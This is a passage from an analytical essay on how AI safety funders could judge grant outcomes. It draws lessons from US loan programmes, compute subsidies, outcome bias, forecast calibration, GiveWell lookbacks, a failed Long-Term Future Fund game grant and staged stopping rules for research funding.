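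A negative rate means the government expects to make money. The 2026 budget assumed $16 billion in Section 1703 loans at a rate of 14%, which implies an expected cost of about $2.3 billion. The department later expected to lend only about $1 billion under that section in 2026. The programme's average cost will look much lower because the department made fewer risky loans.

O'Dell Dean and Urecki object that the official estimates are too pessimistic and should follow the programme's historical losses more closely. But those losses are a limited guide to future ones, because most of the completed loans are more than ten years old and a new reactor design doesn't carry the same risks as a solar farm. In one respect the estimates may be too optimistic, because they discount at the government's own borrowing rate. That rate includes no extra charge for the risk that many borrowers default together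 in a recession, when taxpayers can least afford it.

AI safety funders could copy the way the US government updates its forecasts of loan costs. Each year, the Office of Management and Budget re-estimates the cost of every past group of loans and publishes the new estimate beside the original. It also separates changes caused by interest rates from those caused by everything else, mainly how borrowers performed. Readers can then see whether a lender misjudged its borrowers or interest rates moved against it. A grant-maker has no interest payments to track, but it could publish what it expected from a group of grants, what it expects now and why the estimate changed.

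### The lender's lopsided payoff

A lender can lose everything it lent if the borrower collapses, but it only gets its money back with interest even if the borrower becomes one of the world's most valuable companies. In the earlier example, the lender breaks even only if borrowers default on about 3% or less of its money. A philanthropist who expects 90% of projects to fail could never recover the losses through interest, however large the successes were.

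In *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, the economist Mazzucato (2026) thinks governments should take shares in the companies they support. Under the original agreement, she writes, the US Department of Energy would have received three million Tesla shares only if the company failed, when they would have been worth little. She would have reversed the condition, so that taxpayers got the shares if Tesla succeeded. The gains could then have covered the government's losses on Solyndra and paid for new investments.

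The principle is sound, but her figures look wrong. She says Tesla's shares traded between $258 and $479 in 2013, but they stayed below $200 all year and were at roughly $100 in the middle of it, just after the company repaid its loan. At that price, three million shares would have been worth about $300 million, a little over half of what Solyndra lost. The shares would have needed to reach $176 each to cover the whole loss. A government that kept them for another decade would have made far more, but nobody knew that in 2013, and officials would have had to defend holding a volatile stock that long.

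Share ownership can leave the government with stakes in the weaker companies, because the strongest can often borrow elsewhere and may refuse to give up shares. A government that owns part of a company also gains when its share price rises, so it may regulate the company less strictly. Profit-sharing avoids some of these problems. Under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor factories, companies receiving more than $150 million had to share profits above an agreed level.

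The Energy Department has also tried taking ownership stakes. In 2010 it adopted terms that could give it shares in return for extra risk, and it recently took a stake in a Nevada lithium mine that it was already lending to. An AI safety funder could do the same with a company, but not with a nonprofit, which has no shares. A stake in an AI developer would also give the funder a financial interest in the developer's growth, which could make the funder a less reliable critic of the developer's safety record.

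### The case against making such loans

Some critics think the government should not make these loans at all. Furchtgott-Roth calls Solyndra an example of the dangers of officials choosing which new industries to support. Her most damaging evidence is that the department already wanted to lend to Solyndra under President George W. Bush, but career staff at the White House budget office refused because they thought the project financially unsound. If the budget staff had good reasons and later officials ignored them, Solyndra was an avoidable failure, and the portfolio argument doesn't excuse it.

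Her list of other failures is less persuasive. It includes Ener1, which received a grant from the department rather than a loan, and Range Fuels, which had a grant from the department and a loan guarantee from the Department of Agriculture. Listing bankruptcies can also make the losses look much larger than they were. Abound Solar had a $400 million guarantee but had used only about $70 million when the department cut it off. Beacon Power went bankrupt after drawing $39 million, but Primack reported that its sale could recover 70% of the loan.

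A deeper objection is that if a project is likely to repay, a private lender should be willing to finance it, and if none will, taxpayers should be wary too. The usual reply is that private lenders ignore benefits that go to other people. The department lent $4.6 billion towards the first five American solar farms larger than 100 megawatts, starting in 2011. If these projects made banks more willing to finance the next fifty, the gain would not appear in the department's accounts. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how long the banks would have waited without the loans.

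Primack, who is generally sceptical of governments acting as investors, was impressed that the department's borrowers often had to raise private money alongside the loan. He called this "a sort of capitalist peer review". Raising private money makes default less likely, since other investors have checked the project and put their own money at risk. But a project that easily attracts private investors is more likely to go ahead without public help. Funders of AI safety research who insist on co-funding face the same trade-off, and should ask each co-funder what it would have done if they had declined to fund the project.

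### What a compute subsidy adds

Recipients do not repay computing credits, so the funder has no loss rate to report. The credits' face value is the easiest figure to publish, but it can greatly exaggerate how much they help.

Suppose a funder gives a research group $1 million in cloud computing credits. The group uses $600,000 before the credits expire, but it would have bought $300,000 of computing with its own money anyway. The subsidy therefore added $300,000 of computing, less than a third of the credits' face value. Each extra dollar of computing cost the funder $3.33 if it paid for all the credits up front, or $2 if it paid only for those the group used.

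The other $300,000 may still be useful, because the group can now spend its own money on something else. If it hires an engineer, the credits have worked partly like a cash grant. The $400,000 in expired credits bought nothing, but the loss depends on who supplied them. A cloud company with idle chips gives up very little when credits expire. On a public supercomputer with a queue, unused time may have kept another team from running its experiment.

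How much computing the group would have bought without the credits matters most and is also the hardest number to check. If it would have bought $500,000 of computing anyway, the credits added only $100,000. Applicants have a reason to claim that they could afford nothing, so a funder should look at what they spent in the previous year and ask for their budget before offering any credits. It could also check how much computing narrowly rejected applicants went on to buy, which is the same kind of comparison that would help MATS.

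High usage of compute credits can be a sign of poor planning. A careful team might answer its question with $200,000 of computing, while a careless one might spend $600,000 on badly planned runs. If the funder renews credits for whoever used the most, teams will learn to run unnecessary experiments. The funder would do better to ask which experiments the team completed, which of them it couldn't have run without the credits, and whether the results changed anybody's plans.

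Public programmes mostly report what they hand out. The National Science Foundation launched the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on government machines and on computing donated by companies, and it publicises the number of projects and students it has supported. Britain's AI Research Resource, whose main machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, allocates time in GPU hours (one hour on one specialised chip). The British government's best-known target for it is to increase its capacity twentyfold by 2030. Readers can tell from these figures whether researchers have access to machines, but not how much of the work would have happened anyway or what anybody learned from it.

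The Alignment Project checks final reports against agreed outcomes. This comes closer to what a funder wants to know, but it can't separate the effect of computing time from that of the grant. The AI Security Institute could learn more by asking teams halfway through whether they would swap some of their remaining computing time for cash, and at what rate. A team that would accept £20,000 in place of £100,000 of computing values it at no more than a fifth of its list price.

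### Loans to AI safety organisations

There are few public examples of loans to AI safety organisations. The funders described earlier mostly report grants, and none appears to publish a loss rate on loans. The clearest example is a loan from Jaan Tallinn that helped Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, buy its conference campus in Berkeley. Most safety research produces no comparable asset, but a campus can earn rent from events and be sold if the organisation runs short of money, which gives a lender some hope of repayment.

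When borrowers can repay, lending lets a funder use the same money more than once. Suppose a funder has $10 million and lends it without interest for two years at a time, losing 20% in each round. It can lend $10 million, then $8 million, then $6.4 million, and so on, for a total of $33.6 million in ten years, compared with $10 million in grants. Ignoring the last repayments and the disadvantage of waiting, lending does more good if a dollar lent achieves at least 30% as much as a dollar given.

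That is plausible for a company that sells security tests to AI developers and needs cash until its customers pay. It is much less plausible for a research group with no income, which would have to repay the loan out of its next grant. The lender's books would then show a full repayment, even though another donor had paid for the work. Also, $23.6 million of the lending in this example happens after the first two years, so a funder who expects dangerous AI systems within two years should prefer to spend the money now.

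## Telling an avoidable failure from bad luck

To tell an avoidable failure from an unlucky one, an evaluator has to judge the decision by what the funder knew when it made the grant. But the evaluator already knows how the project ended, which makes the decision harder to judge fairly.

### Judging a decision by its result

People rate the same decision as better if it happened to turn out well, a problem psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in five studies (*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 1988). Students read about medical decisions and gambles, learned how each one turned out, and rated the decision or the person who made it. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the outcome should not have affected their ratings.

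In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. The gamble had an expected value of $240, so his choice was reasonable whether or not he won. On a scale from −30 to +30, the students rated the choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing.

The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each participant read about a man with heart disease whose operation would probably add five years to his life but had an 8% chance of killing him, and learned either that it succeeded or that it failed. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated a physician's decision to operate at 1.81 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. This gap was smaller when the patient made the decision, and it persisted even among people who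 said that outcomes shouldn't count.

Results are still useful as evidence. The participants had all the facts, whereas someone evaluating a grant usually doesn't know how carefully the funder worked, and careless grants presumably fail more often. Suppose a funder checks half of its grants carefully and half carelessly, and that 30% of the first half succeed but only 10% of the second. If a grant fails, the chance that the funder checked it carelessly rises from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%. One failure should therefore change an evaluator's mind slightly, and much less than it usually does.

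### Preventable, complex and intelligent failures

A failure is much stronger evidence of a mistake in routine work than in speculative work. Imagine a clinic that keeps 99% of its vaccine batches cold if the staff follow the procedure and 80% if they don't. If an evaluator initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, one spoiled batch raises the probability that the staff didn't follow the procedure from 50% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%.

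Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, divides failures into three kinds. Preventable failures happen in familiar work when somebody departs from a process known to be sound. Complex failures happen when several things go wrong together, any one of which might have been harmless alone, often in a hospital or a similarly complicated organisation. Intelligent failures come from well-planned experiments in new areas, where nobody could have learned the answer without trying.

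An intelligent failure is roughly what a funder would call bad luck, and a preventable one is usually avoidable. Complex failures could be either. If a safety project collapses because its only engineer leaves in the same month that an AI company withdraws access to a model, the funder could not have predicted the coincidence, but it could have noticed that the project depended on one engineer and one company.

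A single research grant can also fail in several of these ways. The outcome of its central experiment may be very uncertain, while hiring, payroll and access to data are ordinary management tasks. The risk inherent in research excuses a failed experiment, but not a team that never had the staff to run one.

### Four questions about a failed grant

These distinctions suggest a test that an evaluator can apply to any failed grant:

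- What did the funder know when it signed the grant?
- What else could it have learned at reasonable cost?
- What did it forecast, and how confident was it?
- Has the same fault ruined other grants?

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations to health programmes in poor countries, already sorts its setbacks in a similar way. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a researcher compares two delayed projects. Covid-19 disrupted a pneumonia programme in Tanzania, which needed about $1 million more as a result, and he thought GiveWell could hardly have predicted this. A presidential election delayed the rollout of a malaria vaccine in Kenya, and GiveWell should have anticipated that because election dates are public.

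How much a funder should spend on checking a grant depends on the grant's size and the chance of finding a problem. If there is a 5% chance that a hidden obstacle will ruin a £100,000 grant, a check that is sure to find it saves 0.05 × £100,000 = £5,000 on average. The funder should make a few phone calls, but a £20,000 investigation would be worth it only if the chance of an obstacle were above 20%.

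After a grant fails, both its critics and the grantmaker are likely to misremember what they knew before it did. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, found that people who had learned how an event turned out thought that outcome had been more likely all along. They were largely unaware of the change, so they overestimated what they would have known beforehand. A critic with this bias may think the failure was obvious in advance, and a grantmaker may sincerely remember doubts they didn't have.

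A forecast written before the grant fixes both problems. Suppose a grantmaker writes that a project has an 80% chance of hiring two engineers by March, a 60% chance of finishing its experiment by December and a 15% chance of finding anything useful. If the team finds nothing, that is the result the grantmaker expected. If it never hires the engineers, a part of the plan that looked fairly safe has gone wrong, and the evaluator knows to look at hiring. If hiring fails and the forecast didn't mention it, leaving it out may have been the mistake.

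One forecast is weak evidence of a grantmaker's judgement, because an event with an 80% chance of happening still fails to happen one time in five. Judgement has to be assessed across many forecasts, and faults have to be assessed across many grants. A funder can reasonably be surprised the first time a new organisation fails to hire anyone, but after the sixth time it knows how often this happens and should expect it of the seventh.

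### How good are grantmakers' forecasts?

The most detailed public answer comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reviewed the forecasts its staff wrote while investigating grants. Each internal write-up had an optional table where staff could enter predictions, each with a probability and a date. One grantmaker gave a 70% chance that a grantee would soon have staff in two more European countries, and another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant.

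By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and the staff had scored 743 as true or false.

| Forecast probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
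| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. By this standard the staff did quite well except when they were almost certain. Only five of their eight predictions above 90% came true. If each had a 95% chance, three or more would miss only about 0.6% of the time, so the staff were probably overconfident. Eight predictions are too few to tell by how much, and Prieto's method gives a 90% chance that the true rate for such forecasts is between about 35% and 83%.

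A grantmaker can also be well calibrated without knowing anything. Half of the 743 predictions came true, so a grantmaker who answered "50%" every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would have been useless. The *Brier score* penalises such uninformative forecasts. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it comes true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

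Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a workshop talk, breaks this into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

Base uncertainty is the score of someone who knows only how often such predictions come true overall. Here 51% came true, which gives 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.250. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecasts in each row of the table and the share of them that came true. It was 0.004, so it worsened the score very little.

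Resolution measures how well the forecasters separated what would happen from what wouldn't. It is the average squared gap between the share of predictions that came true in each row and the overall share of 51%. The 41 predictions at 80–90% came true 83% of the time, a gap of 0.32, so each contributes 0.32², or about 0.10. The 151 predictions at 40–50% came true 46% of the time and contribute only about 0.003 each, although they make up a fifth of all predictions. Averaged over all 743, resolution is 0.037. The maximum would be 0.25, so the forecasts removed only about 15% of the uncertainty.

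This limits what the forecasts can show about a particular failure. About half of them were between 40% and 70%, and it isn't very surprising when something given those odds doesn't happen. The full set of forecasts is much better evidence, and it shows that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers weren't generally too optimistic about whether grantees would reach their milestones, though a sceptical outsider might have expected them to be.

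Prieto cites an explanation from Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's internal guide to forecasting. Muehlhauser suspected that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of what they know, but that good resolution takes research, and most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes to write. If he is right, sharper forecasts would take much longer, and Prieto wasn't sure they would be worth the grantmakers' time. Untrained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, though on very different questions. Prieto also saw no sign that the staff were getting more accurate over time, so writing forecasts down may not be enough to improve them.

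### Who scores the forecasts?

At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a forecast usually scored it too, because they were normally the one in touch with the grantee. Grantmakers can therefore choose easy questions and read ambiguous results in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. The problem is worse for some questions, such as whether Open Philanthropy will want to renew a grant, because the answer depends partly on the grantmaker's own recommendation.

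The scored forecasts weren't a random sample either. Another 487 were overdue for scoring, mostly because staff waited until a grant came up for renewal to score them. If those 487 did no better than guessing 50%, the average Brier score would rise to about 0.23, still slightly better than chance.

Outside scorers would help, but Prieto lists several difficulties with using them. Some of the information is confidential, the questions are too detailed for outsiders to judge easily, and an outsider who asks too much of grantees could damage relations with them. It would be easier to have a colleague who doesn't know the original probabilities rescore 50 randomly chosen forecasts each year. If the colleague disagreed with the original scores on only two or three, readers could trust the rest.

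Even honest scoring of forecasts measures only part of a grantmaker's job. A prediction about a new hire counts as much toward the score as one about a research result that might change the field, so a funder can forecast well and still choose grants badly. The review covered all of Open Philanthropy's causes, and no separate results for AI grants appear to be public.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events that its researchers considered likely happened a bit less often than they expected, and unlikely ones happened a bit more often. For example, events given a 10–20% chance had an average forecast of 17% and happened 25% of the time. The researchers also noticed that they and their grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. A single project may be late for a good reason, but habitually expecting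 projects to finish sooner than they do is an avoidable fault, and GiveWell could only see it by looking at the forecasts together.

### GiveWell's lookbacks

In 2025 GiveWell began publishing "lookbacks", which compare what a grant achieved with what GiveWell had expected. The most instructive one covers a grant of about $65 million that fell short. GiveWell recommended it in January 2022 for Evidence Action, a charity that installs chlorine dispensers beside wells and springs in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. People turn a valve to add chlorine to a container before filling it with water.

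Evidence Action installed about 24,000 new dispensers, as planned, and spent slightly less than its budget. Its own monitoring showed people using them at about the expected rate. Then a separate study in Kenya, partly funded by GiveWell, found much less chlorine in people's water. GiveWell's September 2025 *Lookback* estimated that the number of users was probably about 20% lower than expected, and that the grant did 5 times as much good per dollar as giving people cash, instead of 7 times. Independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi then had worse results, and by June 2026 GiveWell thought only about a third as many people were using the dispensers as it had first estimated.

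GiveWell believes most of the gap between the monitoring and the surveys arose because field staff departed from the written procedure. They may have chosen the wrong households to visit or misread the chlorine test, which involves matching a water sample to a colour wheel. GiveWell's *Following the Data on Dispensers for Safe Water* explains that lighting and background colours can affect the reading. Several modest errors can combine into a large one. If three errors each reduce the true figure to 70% of the reported one, together they reduce it to 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

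This failure looks at least partly avoidable, mainly because an independent check would have been cheap compared with the grant. GiveWell knew in 2022 that the monitoring might be too favourable and had already cut the estimate by 10%. It had no particular reason to suspect an error this large, and Evidence Action collected better data than most charities do. But the whole case for the grant rested on how many people used the dispensers, and nobody independent had checked. A $1 million survey, a made-up but generous figure, would have added 1.5% to the cost of the grant.

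GiveWell wrote in September 2025 that, with hindsight, it probably wouldn't have made the grant at full size, mainly because it had raised less money than expected and now funded only programmes about 10 times as good as cash transfers. That was a change in GiveWell's circumstances, not a fault in the programme. But GiveWell also thought a smaller grant could have tested whether Evidence Action was able to expand, and it could have realised that in 2022.

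GiveWell's forecasts didn't reveal the problem. It had made 13 for this grant, with an average confidence of 65%, and seven came true. It did best on predictions about the monitoring data, getting six out of seven right. One of those six was that people in the new areas would use the dispensers about as much as people in the old ones. GiveWell scored it as true using the charity's own monitoring figures, which it later found were too high. An AI safety funder that scores its forecasts from grantees' progress reports could make the same mistake.

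Another lookback shows why funders should examine their successes too. GiveWell gave $17 million to New Incentives, which pays small sums to Nigerian parents who get their children vaccinated. GiveWell expected the grant to prevent about 4,000 deaths and now estimates 8,000, because the programme cost half as much per child as forecast. The charity deserves some credit for finding savings, but part of the difference came from a fall in the Nigerian currency, which meant each dollar paid for more. GiveWell nearly turned the grant down because its estimated value was close to the minimum for funding. If it had, the mistake would not have appeared in a list of failed grants.

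### Forecasting AI safety grants with and without the money

Nothing comparable to these lookbacks appears to exist for AI safety, but in mid-2026 a company that sells an AI forecasting tool tried it on 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donors at the end of July. For each one, the tool estimated the chance of a specific result by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. The company chose results in which an outsider publicly stakes something on the project's work. Here are five of them:

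| Applicant | Result | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its statements | $1m | 39% | 70% |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or safety institutes report using its tools in official tests | $1.96m | 21% | 31% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
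| Timaeus | Two unconnected safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |
| Tarbell Center | Two official government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

These forecasts separate a project's chance of success without the grant from the grant's effect on that chance, which ordinary grant forecasts combine. Across all 18 rows of the full list, the expected number of successes is 5.9 if the donor gives nothing and 8.5 if it meets every request, at a total cost of about $15.8 million. The portfolio would then have a hit rate of 47%, but about 70% of its successes would have happened without the grants. Each additional success would cost about $6 million.

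These figures are much less reliable than they look. The company has a product to sell, the tool didn't contact any applicants, and nobody will know the results until the end of 2028. The results also differ in importance, so a cheap success may be worth little. Even in 2029, nobody will be able to check both forecasts for the same project. If a donor gives ControlAI the full $1 million, the 39% forecast for no donation can't be tested. Donors could test the predicted difference only by comparing many funded proposals with similar unfunded ones, ideally after choosing at random which to fund.

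Human grantmakers could use the same format now. A grantmaker who writes "30% with our money, 20% without" makes a claim about what would happen without the grant, and others can dispute it.

### One success in twenty

With enough forecasts, a funder can check whether bad luck is a believable excuse for a poor record. Suppose a funder gave each of 20 independent grants a 30% chance of success, and only one succeeded. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this result or a worse one is

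0.7^20 + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7^19 = 0.0008 + 0.0068 = 0.8%.

If each grant's true chance of success was 10%, one success or none would happen 39% of the time. That makes the result about 50 times as likely as it would be if the funder's forecasts were right. An evaluator who began 80% sure of the forecasts, and gave the 10% figure the other 20%, should now be only about 7% sure of them. Overconfidence is a much better explanation than bad luck, even though the evaluator may be unable to identify any one grant as a mistake.

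This inference can fail if the grants' outcomes are correlated. If the 30% came from a 50% chance that a shared assumption was true and a 60% chance of success if it was, at most one grant would succeed about half the time. The funder should therefore record which assumptions each grant depends on before it knows the results, since it's easy to find a convenient shared cause afterwards.

The Brier score would give a misleadingly good impression of this funder. Nineteen failures score 0.09 each and the success scores 0.49, for an average of 0.11, or about half of Open Philanthropy's 0.217. The funder gets this score because failures were so common that any low forecast would have done well. The decomposition reveals the problem:

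0.0625 − 0 + 0.0475 = 0.11

The base uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so someone who forecast 5% every time would have scored less than half as much. The miscalibration of 0.0625 is about 15 times Open Philanthropy's. Resolution is zero because the funder assigned every grant the same probability. Funders of risky research should therefore publish both the score and how often their predictions came true.

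### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000 to Lone Pine Games, a small studio, to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem. The problem is how to build an AI system that lets people switch it off, even though being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goal. Almost two years later, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum searched for the game and found only the fund's own record of the grant.

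The critic thought the grant had been a poor idea from the start, because popular videos from 2017 already explained the problem clearly and the same money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives. The grant's main evaluator replied that such projects are very uncertain, that most early software ventures produce nothing, and that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a good engineer's time. The evaluator accepted that the grant was bad in retrospect and probably wouldn't make it again, partly because nothing had come of it and partly because money had been unusually plentiful in mid-2022.

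The studio had released a city-building game in 2020, so the fund knew it could finish one. The studio abandoned that game in 2023, as the critic pointed out, but this can't count against a decision made in 2022. The existing videos are a fairer objection, though a game might reach people who don't watch them. The fund's managers disagreed about games as a medium. One noted that a well-known game about an AI making paperclips drew over 450,000 players in 11 days and had no effect on AI safety that he could trace. The evaluator knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through that game and thought that this alone was probably worth more than $100,000.

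The evaluator's point about salaries also counts against the grant. If the grant could pay for only a few months of engineering, the fund could have foreseen in 2022 that it might not be enough to finish and market a game. A small studio may work for less than an engineer in San Francisco, but in that case the salary comparison is a poor defence of the grant.

Little is public about what the fund asked the studio, but another manager confirmed that payments were not tied to progress and said that tying them might have been a good idea. A first payment of $20,000 for a playable prototype would have limited the loss to a fifth of the $100,000 grant if the studio never delivered one. The manager warned that agreeing on such conditions can double the time needed to evaluate an application. That would be a good reason to skip them for a $5,000 grant, but it seems a weak one for a $100,000 grant.

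The biggest gap is that the fund has published no forecast for this grant. The evaluator says that failure is the default outcome, but nobody can check whether the fund believed that when it made the grant. Separate forecasts for the studio finishing the game and for the game influencing anybody would have helped. Most people would forgive a finished game that nobody played, because popularity is very hard to predict. But as one commenter argued, whether a paid creator produces anything at all should be much less uncertain.

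Repeated failures may point to an avoidable cause rather than bad luck. The critic claimed to have found many similar cases, mostly creators who had produced very little and independent researchers who had published nothing, but gave no list or count. A fund manager asked for the list to compare it with the fund's internal progress reports. The critic may have picked the worst examples, and a researcher can do useful work without publishing, so the claim is only a reason to look further.

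The comparison with saving children's lives is irrelevant to whether this failure was avoidable. Donors gave the money for work on the long-term future, so the fund could not have spent it on malaria nets. The abundance of money in 2022 is more relevant because it can justify funding weaker projects, though not skipping easy checks, which take the same effort in any year.

The public evidence suggests that this was a weak bet. One manager, who believed he hadn't voted on it, guessed that it fell below the fund's standard at the time, but he said so after the game had failed to appear, when outcome bias would push anyone towards that view. The clearest avoidable mistake was the lack of staged payments, which made the loss larger than necessary. We can't tell whether the fund was also careless in choosing the project without records that it hasn't published. The fund could find out whether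 such failures were common by drawing 20 creators at random from its 2022 grants and counting how many had delivered what they promised.

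## Rules for deciding when to stop funding a project

Paying the video game studio in stages would have helped the Long-Term Future Fund only if the fund had known when to withhold the next payment. A funder should keep funding a project only if its *continuation value*, the expected benefit of carrying on from today, is greater than the remaining cost and no other use of the money would do more good. The rule is hard to apply because the funder has to estimate the continuation value from incomplete and sometimes misleading signs of progress.

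### One project with one milestone

Suppose a project has a 20% chance of producing a result worth $20 million and otherwise produces nothing. It needs $2 million to reach a milestone and $1 million more to finish. Projects that will succeed meet the milestone 90% of the time, and the others meet it 40% of the time.

Out of 100 such projects, 20 would succeed if the funder supported them all to completion. Of those 20, 18 meet the milestone, and so do 32 of the 80 that would fail. A project that meets the milestone therefore has an 18 in 50 chance of success, and one that misses it has a 2 in 50 chance.

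| | Meets the milestone | Misses the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of success afterwards | 36% | 4% |
| Continuation value | $7.2m | $0.8m |
| Remaining cost | $1m | $1m |
| Decision | Continue | Stop |

A funder who always funds a project to the end can expect a net value of 0.2 × $20 million − $3 million = $1.0 million. A funder who stops after a miss pays the last $1 million only half the time, so they can expect 0.5 × $7.2 million − $2 million − 0.5 × $1 million = $1.1 million.

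The right to stop adds only $0.1 million because stopping saves $0.5 million on average but also drops one in ten of the eventual successes, which costs 0.02 × $20 million = $0.4 million. If a success were worth more than $25 million, the funder should finish the project even after a miss. A safety funder who can't tell whether a success is worth $20 million or $40 million therefore can't decide by arithmetic alone whether to stop after a miss.

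The other half of the rule, which considers other uses of the money, matters most in middling cases. A project with an 8% chance of success and a remaining cost of $1 million has a continuation value of $1.6 million, so it is worth more than it would cost to finish. But if the funder could spend that $1 million on a new project with an expected benefit of $2 million, it should stop the old one.

### Why money already spent does not count

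The $2 million paid before the milestone doesn't affect the decision because the funder can't get it back either way. Paying for the rest of the project after it misses the milestone, just to avoid wasting that money, would be a persistent loss like the last two instalments of the lie-detector grant.

Counting past spending can also make a funder stop too soon. Suppose the project meets its milestone, but the team then discovers that finishing will cost $6 million instead of $1 million. With the $2 million already spent, the total cost is now $8 million, more than the expected benefit of $7.2 million. The funder should still finish the project unless it has a better use for the $6 million, because finishing reduces its expected loss from $2 million to $0.8 million.

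Past spending can matter indirectly. A team that has overspent twice will probably overspend again, so the funder should raise its estimate of the remaining cost. A small foundation that has used up most of its budget may also have good reason to take fewer risks with the rest.

### Roberts and Weitzman's rule for staged research

When a project has many stages, the funder has to allow for all the later chances to stop. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) gives a formula for this. An earlier version was a report for the US Department of Energy (Roberts and Weitzman, 1979), and economists also applied the rule to subsidies for making liquid fuel from coal.

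In their model, a project goes through its stages in a fixed order and pays off only at the end, and the funder can stop at any moment. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the current estimate of the final benefit, and σ the standard deviation of that estimate, a measure of how far off it could be. The funder should continue as long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The right-hand side is the average of all the values of Y that are at least as large as μ. The table shows what this means for a project that will cost $3 million to finish.

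| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| None | $3.0m |
| $1.5m | $2.4m |
| $3.0m | $0.9m |
| $6.0m | −$3.1m |

With no uncertainty, deciding when to stop is ordinary cost–benefit analysis. As uncertainty grows, the funder should accept worse prospects, because it can collect the benefit if the news is good and stop if the news is bad. Continuing can make sense even when the expected benefit is negative, as it might be if a new technology is likely to be worse than the existing one. The funder would then be paying for the chance to learn that the new technology is better, and would almost certainly stop before the project was finished.

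This effect is weaker for the project with one milestone. If its initial chance of success were 14%, its expected benefit of $2.8 million wouldn't cover the full $3 million cost. If the funder could stop after a missed milestone, the project would be worth starting, with an expected net benefit of about $50,000.

The formula depends on the strong assumptions that uncertainty follows a normal distribution and shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, so that a project with half its costs still to come has half its uncertainty left. Roberts and Weitzman admitted that little was known about how uncertainty falls in real projects. They gave aircraft as an example of faster learning, since wind-tunnel tests on small models can settle a lot for little money. A funder should be lenient at the start of such a project and stricter towards the end, and should do the reverse if most of the learning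 comes late.

Their model also leaves out sudden breakthroughs. It assumes that a little more work changes the estimate only a little. That assumption fits a team steadily improving a tool better than a mathematician looking for one missing idea.

If a team can choose the order of its work, it should begin with whatever gives the most information per dollar. Suppose the team could run the same test at the start for $0.5 million, leaving $2.5 million to pay afterwards. The expected net value would rise from $1.1 million to 0.5 × ($7.2 million − $2.5 million) − $0.5 million = $1.85 million. The test is no more accurate, but the funder learns that a project is bad before paying for most of it.

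### Stop, finish or test again

A funder who considers only whether to stop now or pay for everything that remains can easily underestimate the value of continuing. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) proves that, for any fixed plan of experiments, the best rule is to compare that value with the value of stopping now. The value of continuing depends on the funder's later decisions, so the funder has to calculate it backwards from the end.

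After a miss, for instance, the project has a 4% chance of success and isn't worth finishing. But the funder might be able to buy a second, independent test with the same accuracy. The project would have a 42% chance of passing it, and passing would raise its chance of success to 8.6%, enough to justify the last $1 million. On average the option is worth 0.036 × $20 million − 0.42 × $1 million = $0.3 million, so the funder should pay for the second test if it costs less than that. This calculation doesn't hold if the second test would go wrong for the same reason as the first, such as a faulty dataset that both rely on.

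### Choosing among competing projects

Most funders must decide which of many projects should get the next payment. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that, under certain conditions, a funder can give each project a score based on that project alone and always fund the one with the highest score. This score, the *Gittins index*, is the highest ratio of expected benefit to expected effort that the project offers if the funder can stop it at the best time. The full version also discounts later benefits and effort.

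Without discounting, the project in the example starts with a score of 1.44, which is its expected benefit of $3.6 million divided by its expected cost of $2.5 million if the funder stops after a miss. The score rises to 7.2 if the project meets its milestone and falls to 0.8 if it doesn't. If a rival project scores 1.2, the funder should start with this project and switch to the rival after a miss.

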